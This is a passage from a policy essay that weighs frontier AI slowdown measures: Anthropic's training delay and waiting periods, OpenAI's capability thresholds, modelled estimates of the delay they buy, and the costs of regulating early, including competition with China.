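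Outsiders have trouble checking such measures. techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and that Anthropic itself decides what counts as capabilities research, which the 14-day wait covers, and what counts as safety work, which is exempt. It still accepts that Anthropic delayed something, because the company had already disclosed the delay in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Anthropic has also let METR examine internal data and interview staff, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, so an outside group could in principle check the wait. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports audits and tests but asks how they would be enforced.

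A company that pauses alone also cannot be sure its rivals will too. OpenAI's answer, announced on the same day as Amodei's, is a set of shared capability thresholds, with companies required to prove that their safeguards are good enough before a model passes each one. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the proposal leaves open how the thresholds would be enforced. OpenAI would set them partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but its chief scientist concedes that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories. The measure also misses gains from step-by-step reasoning, so a model could become much more dangerous without crossing a perplexity threshold.

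### How much time the waits buy

The AI Futures Project modeled how long Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay would postpone the arrival of dangerous capabilities. Its median estimate is only two to three days, because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime. Lifland (2026), who reports the estimate in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks it is slightly too low.

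The waiting period has a larger effect because it applies to every new frontier model. The table combines Lifland's medians with those from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), which uses the same team's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work | Delay to superintelligence |
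|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months for 60 to 90 days | 3.5 to 5 months for 60 to 90 days | 126 days |

A company that waits to use a new model can still do research with its previous one. Suppose research goes three times as fast with the new model as with people alone, and 2.5 times as fast with the old one. During a 60-day wait, the company does as much research with the old model as it would have done in 50 days with the new one, so it loses only 10 days. The loss repeats with each generation of models.

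These estimates all come from one family of models, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. If they are roughly right, the waits would gain far less time than Amodei hopes to gain by slowing down. Gould and Bostock quote his earlier argument that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. They find that each day of waiting beyond the first 14 adds about 1.9 days of delay. If that rate held for longer waits, a one-year delay would require waiting about six months.

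Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that this probably requires an agreement with China. The mathematician Olle Häggström is harsher. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares the plan to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 when they ought to stop.

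The days of delay are only part of the benefit, though. Amodei said the pretraining delay let Anthropic move staff to security and fix more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems. If one of those problems would have let a thief copy the company's best model, fixing it could be worth much more than two or three days of delay. Lifland also values the 14-day wait as practice for longer ones.

### The price of acting early

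In the regret table, preparing early has a regret of 8 if AI progress stalls. Sarma and colleagues list some reasons the real figure could be higher. Large companies can afford to comply with new rules more easily than start-ups can, so early regulation may concentrate AI in fewer hands. It may also hold back defensive uses of AI and discourage research without anyone knowing what was lost. They add that the possibility of catastrophe can seem to justify almost any precaution, because each extra measure might be the one that prevents it.

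Companies that slow down also risk losing ground to competitors, as OpenAI said of pausing. Amodei called six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are usually within a few months of each other and seldom lead Chinese models by more than six to twelve months. If every American company paused for six weeks and China kept its pace, the pause could use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead.

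Chinese companies might slow down if American companies did. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that they are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow the Americans closely. They learn from American models and save money by using methods that American companies have already proved. If American companies held back new releases, Chinese companies would have less to copy. ChinaTalk expects limits on computing power or automated research to shrink America's lead, but probably not eliminate it.

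These costs matter most when triggers are slow. If the staged plan costs 60 in a takeoff, preparing early has the lower maximum regret only if it costs less than 40 in a stall. If it costs more, both plans are bad, and the government would gain more from responding faster than from choosing between them.

Some of the preparation for a fast response is fairly cheap and useful in any future. A government can hire people who know how to test AI, pass a law that sets out emergency powers and their limits, and build a system for paying people who lose their jobs. It can hold off on costly restrictions on research until a trigger is reached. In the licensing example, work on a law that took two years had to start when AI could manage 10-hour tasks. If only six months of work remained, the government could wait to start it until AI could manage tasks of about 315 hours.
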